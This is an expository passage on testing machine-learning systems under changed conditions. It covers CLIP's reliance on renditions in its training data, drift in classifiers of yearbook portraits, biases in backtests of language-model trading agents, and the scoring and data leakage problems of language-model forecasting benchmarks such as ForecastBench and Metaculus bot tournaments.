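The pruning deleted web images that closely matched a test sketch, such as a similar sketch of a dog, but left many other sketches. A model might learn from the remaining sketches how drawings represent objects, and combine this with what it learned about dogs from photographs.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole style. They labeled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether the picture preserved fine surface texture. They trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest of the collection and kept only the images sorted with high confidence, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also applied the classifiers to the images left after the 2023 pruning and found that at least 6.4%, or more than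 11 million, were still renditions.

They then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million images and evaluated them on test sets from which they had removed pictures of the wrong style.

| Training images | Average accuracy on natural images | Average accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

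Without renditions in the training data, the model's accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while its accuracy on natural images stayed about the same. Like the weather model trained without strong cyclones, it did badly only on the kind of input missing from its training. Its effective robustness on sketches and renditions dropped close to that of models trained on ImageNet. On ObjectNet and the re-collected photographs, its effective robustness was as high as that of a model trained on all kinds of web images.

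The filtering might also have removed some types of object, which the researchers did not control for. This is unlikely to explain the result, because the model trained on natural images still recognized objects well in photographs. The filtering also removed ambiguous images, but adding back only clear renditions was enough to restore the score. Adding more photographs did not close the gap. As the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained only on natural images stayed at about 40% of the comparison model's accuracy on most rendition tests.

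Some ability did carry over from photographs to renditions. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

| Study | What the researchers took away | What remained of CLIP's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Most of the language, with the web images kept | Nearly all |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023 | Web images closest to the test sketches | About 31 of 36 points on sketches |
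| Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2024 | All clear renditions and ambiguous images | Little on renditions, all of it on photographs |

These results are compatible, because each study removed something different. CLIP depends on having seen many renditions, but not much on having seen near copies of the test sketches. Coverage may still explain the results on photographs, because web photographs probably include many objects at odd angles, and neither pruning study removed such pictures as a group.

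### A century of yearbook portraits

Even a classifier that covers today's pictures well may fail as fashions and cameras change. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, July 2026) compared how well 21 models could tell male from female students in 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks between 1905 and 2013. For each possible cutoff year, the researchers trained 12 of the models from scratch on all portraits up to that year, then tested them on that year and every later one. The other nine models used frozen encoders, which are networks trained earlier on other images and then left unchanged, so only a simple classifier on top learned from the portraits. The encoders included CLIP, its newer relative SigLIP, and DINOv3, which learned from images without captions.

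| Model | Accuracy in the cutoff year | Accuracy in later years | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 93% | 79% | 14 |
| Frozen CLIP encoder | 73% | 64% | 9 |
| Small fully connected network | 69% | 62% | 7 |
| Frozen DINOv3 encoder | 66% | 58% | 8 |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models with the best scores at training time are often the least robust, because they rely on details specific to the training period. The convolutional networks, which build features from small patches of the image, lost the most accuracy. But guessing gives about 50% on this task, so a model that starts at 66% can lose only about 16 points. The large convolutional network was still the most accurate model in later years. An operator who chose the model with the smallest drop in accuracy would get one that misclassifies 38% of later portraits.

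These results fit the accuracy-on-the-line pattern well. The 21 models rank in the same order by accuracy in the cutoff year as by accuracy in later years, except in places 15 to 18.

The losses also depend heavily on the cutoff. When the training portraits ended in 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21 points on average and the convolutional networks lost 17, which reverses the overall order. When they ended in 1978, every family did better on later years than on 1978 itself. An operator has only one cutoff, so the loss observed after deployment reflects the years that happened to follow as much as it reflects the model.

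The frozen encoders may also have had an unfair advantage, because CLIP's training images from the web probably include portraits from after the cutoff years. CLIP's accuracy was still low, perhaps partly because the researchers had reduced the portraits to 32 by 32 pixels.

### When the training data are not public

OpenAI never published CLIP's training images, and testers of commercial models usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. Whether this matters depends on the use. A company that wants to sort sketches can rely on a good score on sketches even if it comes entirely from coverage, but that score is weak evidence of how well the model handles thermal images or other pictures that are rare on the web.

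A public collection such as LAION can stand in for the private data, since both come from the web. The tester finds the closest public image for each test image, groups the test images by similarity, and scores the model on each group. The tester then scores an older classifier, trained only on ImageNet, on the same groups as a baseline. If the tested model's lead over the older one shrinks as similarity falls, coverage probably explains part of the lead. The private data may still contain images that the public collection lacks, so this method can reveal coverage but can't rule it out.

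A tester can also compare a closed model with open ones that do about equally well on photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues released the models from their 2024 study, some trained only on natural images and some on mixtures of natural images and renditions. If the closed model recognizes renditions about as well as the models trained on mixtures, its training data probably contained renditions too. This is only indirect evidence, because a new training method that generalized better could produce the same result.

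The test set also needs checking. When the same researchers labeled 1,000 images from ImageNet-R by hand, only 859 were clearly renditions. Photographs and mixed images in such a test can raise a model's score without showing that it recognizes renditions. The model trained only on natural images scored 22.0% on the original rendition tests but 17.8% on the cleaned ones.

If labels for the new conditions are scarce, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate accuracy from how often pairs of models agree on the new images. The method needs no labels or training data, but it relies on the linear pattern, which was absent for the tissue slides.

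The most direct method is to collect new test images. Images made after the model's training ended can't be copies of its training images, but they can still be of a kind the training data covered, such as sketches, so the tester has to change the conditions as well. A factory, for example, could use its own thermal camera or photograph parts under lighting that is unlikely to appear in images on the web. With 200 independent labeled images, the tester can measure an accuracy of about 70% to within roughly six points.

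## Trading agents in rising and falling markets

A trading agent is a program that decides what to buy and sell, and many recent ones use a language model to make the decision. Share prices rise in most years, and almost any program that holds shares makes money in a rising market, so a good record doesn't show whether the agent could cope with a fall. Most published records also come from simulations of past markets. The language model's training data may include information about those markets, much as CLIP's training data already included sketches when researchers tested it on them.

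### Backtests, the Sharpe ratio and buy-and-hold

A backtest applies a strategy to past data one step at a time. The program receives the prices and news available up to a given day and returns an order. The simulation fills the order at a historical price and subtracts trading costs. The result looks like a record of live trading, but no real trades took place, and the developer could look up beforehand how the market had moved.

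Total return is a poor score because a strategy can raise it by taking larger risks. Researchers therefore usually report the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return by its variability:

Sharpe ratio = (average daily return − daily return on cash) / standard deviation of daily returns × √252

The factor √252 converts the daily figure to an annual one, since a year has about 252 trading days. A strategy that beats cash by 0.05% a day on average, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.05 × 15.9, or about 0.8.

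The usual baseline is buy-and-hold, which means buying the share on the first day and keeping it until the last. It needs no model and almost no trading, so an agent that can't beat it has added nothing.

### The FINSABER re-test

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a backtesting framework called FINSABER to check the good results reported for earlier language-model traders. They list nine earlier systems, seven of them with stated test periods. These periods ranged from three months to two years, and four of the seven tests used fewer than ten stocks.

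FinMem, one of those four systems, gives a language model a layered memory of past events. Its developers reported results for about six months, from October 2022 to April 2023. Li and colleagues reran FinMem over the same months with two OpenAI models and got quite different Sharpe ratios.

| Share | FinMem, as reported | Re-run with GPT-4o | Re-run with GPT-4o mini | Buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
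| Tesla | 2.679 | 0.404 | 0.927 | −0.342 |
| Netflix | 2.017 | 0.896 | 1.704 | 1.326 |
| Amazon | 0.233 | −0.968 | 0.297 | −0.460 |
| Microsoft | 1.440 | 0.792 | −0.554 | 0.974 |

In the reported results FinMem beat buy-and-hold on all four shares. In the re-runs it did so with both models only on Tesla.

Li and colleagues also point out that FinMem's Sharpe ratio on Microsoft falls from 1.440 to −1.247 when the test period is two months longer. Most of this difference probably comes from a new run of FinMem rather than the longer period, because the second figure is from a later paper by most of FinMem's developers, and Microsoft's share price rose during the two extra months.

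The main re-test covers 2004 to 2024. At the start of each year, several fixed methods each select shares from the S&P 500 index of large American companies as it stood at the time, including companies later delisted. Each strategy then trades each share separately for a year. One method picked five shares at random each year, 91 different shares in all, and the other methods brought the total to more than 100. On the random shares, buy-and-hold had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.315. ARIMA, a statistical forecasting method from the 1970s, had 0.255. FinAgent, a language-model trader that also uses tools and reads price charts, had 0.094, and FinMem had −0.253. Buy-and-hold's lead over both agents was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

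Over the longer period FinMem's advantage on Tesla also vanished. Its Sharpe ratio there was 0.641, against 0.630 for buy-and-hold.

### How little six months can show

Chance alone could have produced much of FinMem's reported result. *Optimal Dynamic Strategies on Gaussian Returns* (2019) gives a formula by the economist Andrew Lo for the standard error of a Sharpe ratio, the typical distance between the measured value and the true one. For n daily returns and a daily Sharpe ratio s, it is

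standard error = √((1 + s²/2) / n)

Six months have about 126 trading days, and an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.679 is equivalent to a daily one of 0.169. The formula gives a daily standard error of 0.090, which multiplied by √252 is an annual standard error of 1.4. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.1 to 5.5, so the best result in the table is barely compatible with a strategy that earns no more than cash.

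The standard error shrinks slowly, from about 1 for a one-year record to 0.5 for a four-year record. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which is higher than the ratio for buy-and-hold on the random shares, would need about 16 years before its expected lead over cash reached twice the standard error. *Great year, bad Sharpe?* (2023) compared this sampling noise with the one-year Sharpe ratios of 1,608 exchange-traded funds and concluded that luck has a large effect on whether a ratio looks good.

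Lo's formula also assumes that every day is an independent draw from the same distribution. It measures luck within the conditions that occurred and does not account for a change of regime.

### Three biases in the data

Backtests also tend to overstate a strategy's performance. One cause is survivorship bias, which arises when the test includes only companies that did well enough to still exist, or be famous, today. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark of 56 large American companies. An equal investment in all of them would have returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. An investor in January 2020 could not have known which companies to pick, because the list contains those that went on to stay large. Tesla and Amazon are popular choices for backtests because they, too, are known to have done well.

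Look-ahead bias means that a strategy uses information from after the moment of decision, even if only a few minutes after. Wang backtested a simple rule on 2026 data that buys a share for a day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When headlines carried only a date, the rule could trade at the 4 p.m. closing price on news published later that evening, and it earned 0.32% per trade. Once each headline became visible only at its publication time and trades took place at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

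Data-snooping bias comes from trying many variants on the same period and reporting the best. Suppose a team tests 20 unrelated strategies over six months, and none of them is any good. The measured Sharpe ratios will scatter around zero with a standard error of 1.4, and the best of the 20 will be about 2.6 on average. That is nearly FinMem's figure for Tesla, although nothing suggests that FinMem's result came from such a search. FINSABER limits this bias by testing on many shares and yearly windows, and by leaving the strategies' settings at common defaults.

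### When the model remembers the test period

Language models add a form of look-ahead bias that clean input data can't prevent. A model trained in 2025 has learned about the 2022 market, so it may recall what happened next even if the backtest includes only news from that time. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) notes that FINSABER's safeguards cover the input data but not the knowledge in the model's weights.

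Wang measured this memory directly by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model named the right direction 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53%. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after its training data ends, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

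A trading agent can appear profitable because its model memorized past outcomes in training. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) tested trades placed shortly before companies announced their earnings. An agent based on Google's Gemini earned 0.33% per announcement before its training cutoff when it knew the company's name. After the cutoff, it lost 0.26%. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites *Profit Mirage*, a study in which the Sharpe ratios of language-model traders fell by 51 to 62% after the cutoff.

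A drop in performance at the cutoff may reflect memorisation or a change in the market at about the same time. Hiding names and dates only partly separates the two explanations. The language model in *MemTrial* (2026) beat an equal-weight portfolio by 0.08 percentage points a month before its cutoff and trailed it by the same amount afterwards, although the 21 later months were too few for a significant difference. Hiding the dates did not remove the earlier advantage, perhaps because the model could recognise a period from its pattern of returns.

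Li and colleagues concede that their agents' training data may have included the test years. They argue that this would only have helped the agents, which underperformed buy-and-hold anyway. This is a sound defence of their main result, but it would not apply to a backtest in which the agent wins.

### The same agents in bull and bear years

Li and colleagues also split their 20 years by the S&P 500's return. They called a year a bull market if the index gained at least 20%, a bear market if it lost at least 20%, and sideways otherwise. The table gives the average Sharpe ratios.

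| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

In sideways years, buy-and-hold had a Sharpe ratio of 0.48, while FinAgent's was slightly above zero. The researchers conclude that the agents are too cautious when markets rise and too aggressive when they fall.

Buy-and-hold lost 0.89 points from bull to bear years, while FinMem lost 0.78 and FinAgent 0.50, so unusually high regime sensitivity doesn't explain the agents' poor results. FinAgent had the smallest drop but did worse than buy-and-hold in both kinds of year, so choosing the model with the smallest drop would have been a mistake, as it would have been with the yearbook classifiers.

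The bear column also rests on little evidence. Only one year in the test, 2008, appears to meet the definition, so the column shows how the agents handled a single financial crisis. All five shares went through that crash, so their results are far from independent.

These agents ran on models from 2024. Wang tested six models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, in the crash and rebound of 2020, the bear market of 2022 and the rally of 2026. None was among the largest models on the market. Wang separated market exposure from skill, which in its simplest form means fitting the equation

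agent's return − cash = alpha + beta × (market return − cash)

Beta is the agent's exposure to the market, and alpha is the part of its return that this exposure doesn't explain. Suppose the market beats cash by 10%, and an agent with half its money in a broad index fund and the rest in cash beats cash by 5%. Its beta is 0.5 and its alpha is zero. Wang's version of this calculation also includes exposure to small companies, growth companies and recent winners. In 91 runs, no agent had a significant alpha, and in the median run these exposures accounted for 78% of the return.

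This calculation is useful when a record contains only a rising market. An agent with a beta of 0.5 and no alpha will lose about half as much as the market when prices fall, and its operator can work that out in advance. But agents can change their exposure in a crisis, and the estimate fails if they do. When Wang added an instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain or threatening markets, the share of an agent's money in stocks dropped by 30 percentage points and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.

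### BlindTrade and a gold strategy

Two other trading records show that splitting results by regime can be informative, but that the findings depend heavily on how the analyst makes the split. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) describes BlindTrade, which hides company names to keep its language models from using what they remember. Four language-model agents score the stocks in the S&P 500, a neural network combines the scores, and a policy trained by trial and error divides the money among 20 stocks. The system never holds cash.

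BlindTrade's main result is a Sharpe ratio of 1.40 for January to July 2025, compared with 0.64 for an index fund. It beat the fund in all 20 training runs, and its ratio varied by only 0.22 between runs. But all 20 runs traded the same 145 days, so their agreement rules out a lucky random start in training without ruling out that the period itself was lucky. By Lo's formula, the ratio's standard error from the short period is about 1.3.

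Jeon and Lee then extended the test to include 2024, with somewhat different settings and an earlier end to the training data.

| Period | Sharpe ratio, BlindTrade | Sharpe ratio, index fund | Annual volatility, BlindTrade | Annual volatility, index fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.34 | 1.70 | 29.6% | 12.4% |
| January to July 2025 | 1.02 | 0.54 | 44.2% | 23.2% |

They conclude that the system suits volatile markets better than steadily rising ones. The evidence that it does poorly in rising markets is stronger than the evidence that it does well in volatile ones. If the daily returns of BlindTrade and the fund had a correlation of 0.8, BlindTrade's shortfall in 2024 would be about twice its standard error, while its lead in 2025 would be only about half its standard error.

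Jeon and Lee attribute the poor result in 2024 to a conservative, diversified approach, but that explanation is doubtful because BlindTrade's returns that year were more than twice as volatile as the index fund's. Over the two periods combined, a simple rule that bought the 20 shares with the best mix of strong past returns and low volatility had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 0.69 for BlindTrade. The index fund gained in both periods, so these results don't show how BlindTrade would perform in a falling market like that of 2008.

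*Forecast-to-Fill* (Singha, Aguilera-Toste and Lahiri, 2025) tests a gold trading strategy that uses no language model. The strategy computes a score between 0 and 1 from the slope of the smoothed gold price and whether the price is higher than 50 days earlier. It buys gold futures if the score is at least 0.52 and the slope is positive, and it never bets on a fall. The researchers fitted the settings on ten years of data, tested them on the next six months and repeated this from 2015 to 2025. They report a Sharpe ratio of 2.88 and split the days by the strategy's own signal.

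| Market according to the signal | Days | Annualised return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (above 0.55) | 1,628 | 4.49% | 3.82 |
| Unclear | 49 | 0.02% | 2.03 |
| Falling (below 0.45) | 1,116 | 0.00% | −0.02 |

Nearly all the profit came from days that the signal classed as rising. Singha and colleagues regard this as the intended behaviour, and an investor may accept earning nothing while gold falls. But the zero in the last row is not evidence of skill in falling markets. A signal below 0.45 both classes a day as falling and is too low for the strategy to buy, so it held little or nothing on those days. If gold crashes suddenly, the smoothed price takes time to turn, so the first bad days still count as rising and their losses appear in the top row.

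A split by the actual movement of the gold price, for example by quarter, would be more informative. The headline figure also needs checking, because a table of trading costs in the same paper gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.937 at normal costs and a slightly negative ratio if costs are 50% higher.

### Predicting the mix of regimes

The mixture identity uses the results for each regime to give the overall result for any future mix of regimes. Poudel tested whether this works on real markets, using 25 years of daily prices for ten share indices. A statistical model sorted the days into calm and crisis according to their returns and recent volatility. Poudel then trained five kinds of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, and scored them on the following two years. Moving this window forward gave 84 tests.

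For each test, Poudel computed a penalty by multiplying the size of the difference in regime mix between training and use by a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two regimes apart. The penalty had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the gap in error that the changed mix caused. But Poudel calculated this penalty using the crisis share of the two test years, which nobody knows in advance. When Poudel estimated the penalty from the training years alone, the correlation was 0.084, which is indistinguishable from zero.

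The higher figure partly reflects how Poudel calculated the gap. The calculation used the mixture identity, so the penalty and the gap both contain the composition mismatch as a factor. They would be correlated even if the penalty's other factor were useless, and that factor hardly varied between the tests. The lower figure may understate what forecasting can achieve, because the estimate used the probability that a crisis begins on the next day, which is a poor guide to the share of crisis days over two years. In the earlier example, the market has a 1% daily chance of entering a crisis, but a sixth of all days are crisis days in the long run.

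An operator who can't forecast the mix of market regimes can still calculate the result for several possible mixes. The gold strategy earned 2.6% a year with 58% of days classed as rising. If that share fell to 30% and the return in each regime stayed the same, the strategy would earn 1.3% a year. This calculation works for average returns and error rates but not for Sharpe ratios, because standard deviations don't average in the same way.

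### Who draws the boundaries, and when

All these splits depend on how a regime is defined. FINSABER's rule of 20% per calendar year is simple and hard to bend to suit a strategy. But it counts 2020 as a sideways year, even though the S&P 500 fund lost a third of its value within 23 trading days that spring before recovering to end the year up 17%. It also counts 2022 as sideways, because the fund's 18.6% loss falls just short of the limit, while Wang uses 2022 as the example of a bear market. Defining a bear market as a fall of 20% from the last peak would have moved parts of both years into the bear column and given it more than one crisis.

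A calendar-year label is known only in December, and a statistical model that looks back over a whole series may class a day as crisis partly because of what happened afterwards. Such labels are fine for scoring a finished record, but if a strategy uses them to make decisions, its backtest has look-ahead bias. The gold strategy's labels avoid this problem because they were available on the day, but its developers chose them, and the same signal triggers the trades.

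Choosing the boundaries creates another opportunity for data snooping, since an analyst who has seen the results can look for the split that gives the most favorable ones. Jeon and Lee described 2024 as a bull market and 2025 as volatile. The first label refers to direction and the second to variability, and 2025 could equally have counted as a moderately rising market. Analysts can guard against this problem by writing down the rule for the split before running the test, basing it on the market rather than the strategy's own signal, and repeating the split with a second reasonable definition.

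*A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports that hedge funds commonly test a strategy over at least one full market cycle, with both a bull and a bear phase. Most language-model traders have been tested over far less, but even a full cycle contains only one fall. The market fell for different reasons in 2008, 2020 and 2022, and at very different speeds. An analyst who reports a result for bear markets should therefore also give the number of separate falls it covers and the result for each.

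## Language-model forecasters in quiet and eventful periods

A language-model forecaster takes a question about a future event, such as whether a company will file for a stock-market listing by March, and returns a probability. Several startups now build these systems, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that the systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Public tournaments record many of their forecasts before the event, which rules out the look-ahead bias that distorts backtests of trading agents. But in quiet months most of the dramatic events that people ask about don't happen, so a program that gives them all a low probability will score well.

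### How to score a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. For one question it is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a set of questions is the average. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster assigns a 5% probability to each of 100 events. Each event that happens adds 0.95² = 0.9025 to the forecaster's total score, and each one that doesn't adds 0.05² = 0.0025. The natural baseline is the base-rate forecast, which assigns every event the probability b, the share of events that happened, and has an average score of b(1 − b). Skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average score to the baseline's.

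| Events that happen | Forecaster's Brier score | Base-rate forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| 30 of 100 | 0.2725 | 0.21 | −0.30 |

The score of 0.0475 shows no skill, although it looks excellent. In the eventful period, the same forecaster does worse than both the base rate and a constant forecast of 50%. The base rate is a demanding baseline because nobody knew beforehand that 30 events would happen. A status-quo baseline, fixed at 5% from past experience, would have scored 0.2725, the same as the forecaster.

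A standard formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute reliability and resolution, one groups the questions by stated probability. Reliability measures calibration as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of events that happened in each group, so lower is better. Resolution measures discrimination as the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, b. Uncertainty is b(1 − b) and depends only on the events. In the eventful period the forecaster's score is 0.0625 − 0 + 0.21. Resolution is zero in both periods because the forecaster never distinguished between questions, and only its calibration got worse.

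A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but does nothing to distinguish between them. A better forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated but has a lower (better) Brier score, 0.0085 instead of 0.0099.

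An average Brier score also gives little credit for foreseeing rare events. In another of their examples, half the questions are coin tosses and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events lowers the average from about 0.149 to 0.125. One who instead improves the score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 lowers the average to about 0.1, and would rank higher on a benchmark.

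### Skill on ordinary questions

The answer to real forecasting questions is usually no. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), 28.5% of the 965 test questions about news events had the answer yes, so a constant forecast of 28.5% would score 0.204.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared six models with a base-rate forecast on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The models saw only the question and could not search for news. On events from mid-2025 onwards, the base-rate forecast scored 0.216 (lower is better) and four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192, a skill of 11 to 15%. A small Qwen model scored 0.234, worse than the baseline. Three of the Claude models had training data from after the start of this period, so they may have known some answers, but the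 fourth, Opus 4.1, had no such data and scored best.

Scores varied more by topic than by model. On 34 geopolitical questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, although their overall scores differed by only 0.009. With so few questions, two or three related events could explain much of the geopolitical gap.

### ForecastBench

The best-known live test is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks the organisers publish a new set of questions about events that haven't happened yet, and AI teams have 24 hours to answer. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates the other half from data series using templates, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Each generated question covers up to eight dates,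 from a week to ten years ahead.

In 2024 the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 report *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them on market questions.

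The superforecasters in this comparison answered only once, in July 2024, and the new systems have answered entirely different questions. On market questions, the institute corrects for this by subtracting the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's score on each question. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, also points out in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the superforecasters worked largely alone, though their usual method includes discussion and updating. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

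The market price is a much stronger baseline than the base rate, and participants can see a recent price when they forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a participant would get by submitting that price. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after the difficulty correction. Always forecasting 50% scores about 50, and perfect foresight scores 100.

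| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the shown price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came close. Tying with the superforecasters is therefore an achievement, but most entries would have scored better by copying the market's forecasts.

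Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already considered them nearly settled. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. The standings therefore depend on the mix of settled and open questions, which is another form of the mixture identity's composition mismatch. This effect was much smaller for the strongest entries.

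A forecaster that follows the market also repeats the market's mistakes. Good Judgment recalls that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards expecting the US central bank to stop raising interest rates. Its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. The company argues that an AI anchored to market prices would have shifted with the market. This is plausible, but no AI system has a live record from that week to confirm it.

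### Metaculus's bot tournaments

Metaculus, another forecasting platform, holds seasonal tournaments in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring season, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions and the professionals answered 99 of them.

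The main score compares the combined forecast of the top ten bots with that of the professionals, and zero means they did equally well. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.3 in spring 2026 (95% interval −4.9 to 2.4), and −0.3 in summer 2026 (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). Neither 2026 score differs significantly from zero, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer.

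Both teams face the same questions, so a hard season alone doesn't put the bots at a disadvantage. But an easy season can hide a difference in skill, because both teams give nearly the same probability when the answer is fairly obvious. The 95% interval was less than half as wide in spring 2026 as a year earlier, with about as many questions, so the teams' results on individual questions had moved much closer together. Either better bots or a season with fewer surprises would produce this pattern.

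The spring results by question type are inconclusive. The bots trailed on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and led on numerical ones, but Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Metaculus gave all 65 of its own bots a prompt advising them to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice in most months, but in an eventful one it would push all 65 towards the same error.

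### Leakage and shared causes

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so many developers use backtests instead. They give a model a past date and ask about events that have since been settled. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which later information gets in:

- The choice of questions can reveal the answer. If a tester in 2025 uses the 2021 question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a yes could not have been confirmed yet.
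- Search engines don't reliably filter by date. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned articles on US politics, although the date had no special link with politics until the Capitol riot of 2021.
- Models sometimes know about events after their official training cutoff. One version of GPT-4o denied knowing anything after October 2023, but described a meeting in November once the prompt stated a later cutoff.

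Writing backtest questions from news reports after the events adds another bias. Newspapers seldom report that nothing happened, so the backtest can contain more change than a forecaster would encounter in deployment.

Testers can repair these faults by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by now, using events from after the model's release, and limiting searches to a fixed archive of reliably dated pages. Paleka and colleagues claim that leakage makes the good published results hard to trust, but not that it explains them. They regard live forecasts as the gold standard.

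Live forecasts don't remove the problem of questions that share a cause. Suppose 100 questions about next year all depend on an election that is a coin toss. An honest forecaster gives each question 50% and scores 0.25. A gambler guesses the winner and forecasts every question at 90% or 10% accordingly, scoring 0.01 if the guess is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, an average of 0.41. If several gamblers enter and back different sides, one of them will rank first with a score of 0.01. The 100 questions count as only one observation, like the thousand messages from one quiet month in the spam filter example.

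Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with a new starting date for each, so that one election can't determine all the results. Researchers can also have models forecast events in a simulated world. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the strategy game Freeciv, which can be restarted from the same position many times to show the range of outcomes.

Different models also tend to fail on the same questions, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), the average model did worse than a constant forecast of 50% on about a quarter of the questions, with or without access to search. Because the industry expected Disney's live-action *Moana* to earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend, every model gave that outcome a probability of at least 72%, but the film earned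 less.

### When growth suddenly stops

The most direct evidence on a break in conditions comes from *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026). The researchers showed language models the start of a series of numbers and asked how it would continue. Each model gave five percentiles of its forecast, from the 10th to the 90th, rather than a single probability. The researchers scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold.

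This score can distinguish between forecasters that score the same on a yes-or-no question. Suppose two models both give a 95% chance of more than 500 cases of a disease next month, and 1,000 occur. Their Brier scores are equal, even if one put the upper end of its range at 3,000 cases and the other at 3 million.

For each dataset, the researchers ranked about 30 models by general capability and by accuracy. A positive correlation between the two rankings means that more capable models tended to forecast better.

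| Series | Rank correlation of capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemic, exponential growth and then decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth with a similar drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices, three years ahead from the end of 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles, 1928–1962, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

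The more capable models recognised accelerating growth and projected it further, so their forecasts had larger errors than those of less capable models when it stopped. When growth was linear, the more capable models kept their usual advantage after the trend broke.

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and inflation series because their trends broke, so the forecaster's dilemma seen in the weather records applies here too. The measles data are better evidence because they include every usable season. When the researchers scored the measles forecasts at a single threshold, the capable models' disadvantage disappeared, so a benchmark of yes-or-no questions would not have shown it. ForecastBench planned to add questions about whole distributions in autumn 2026.

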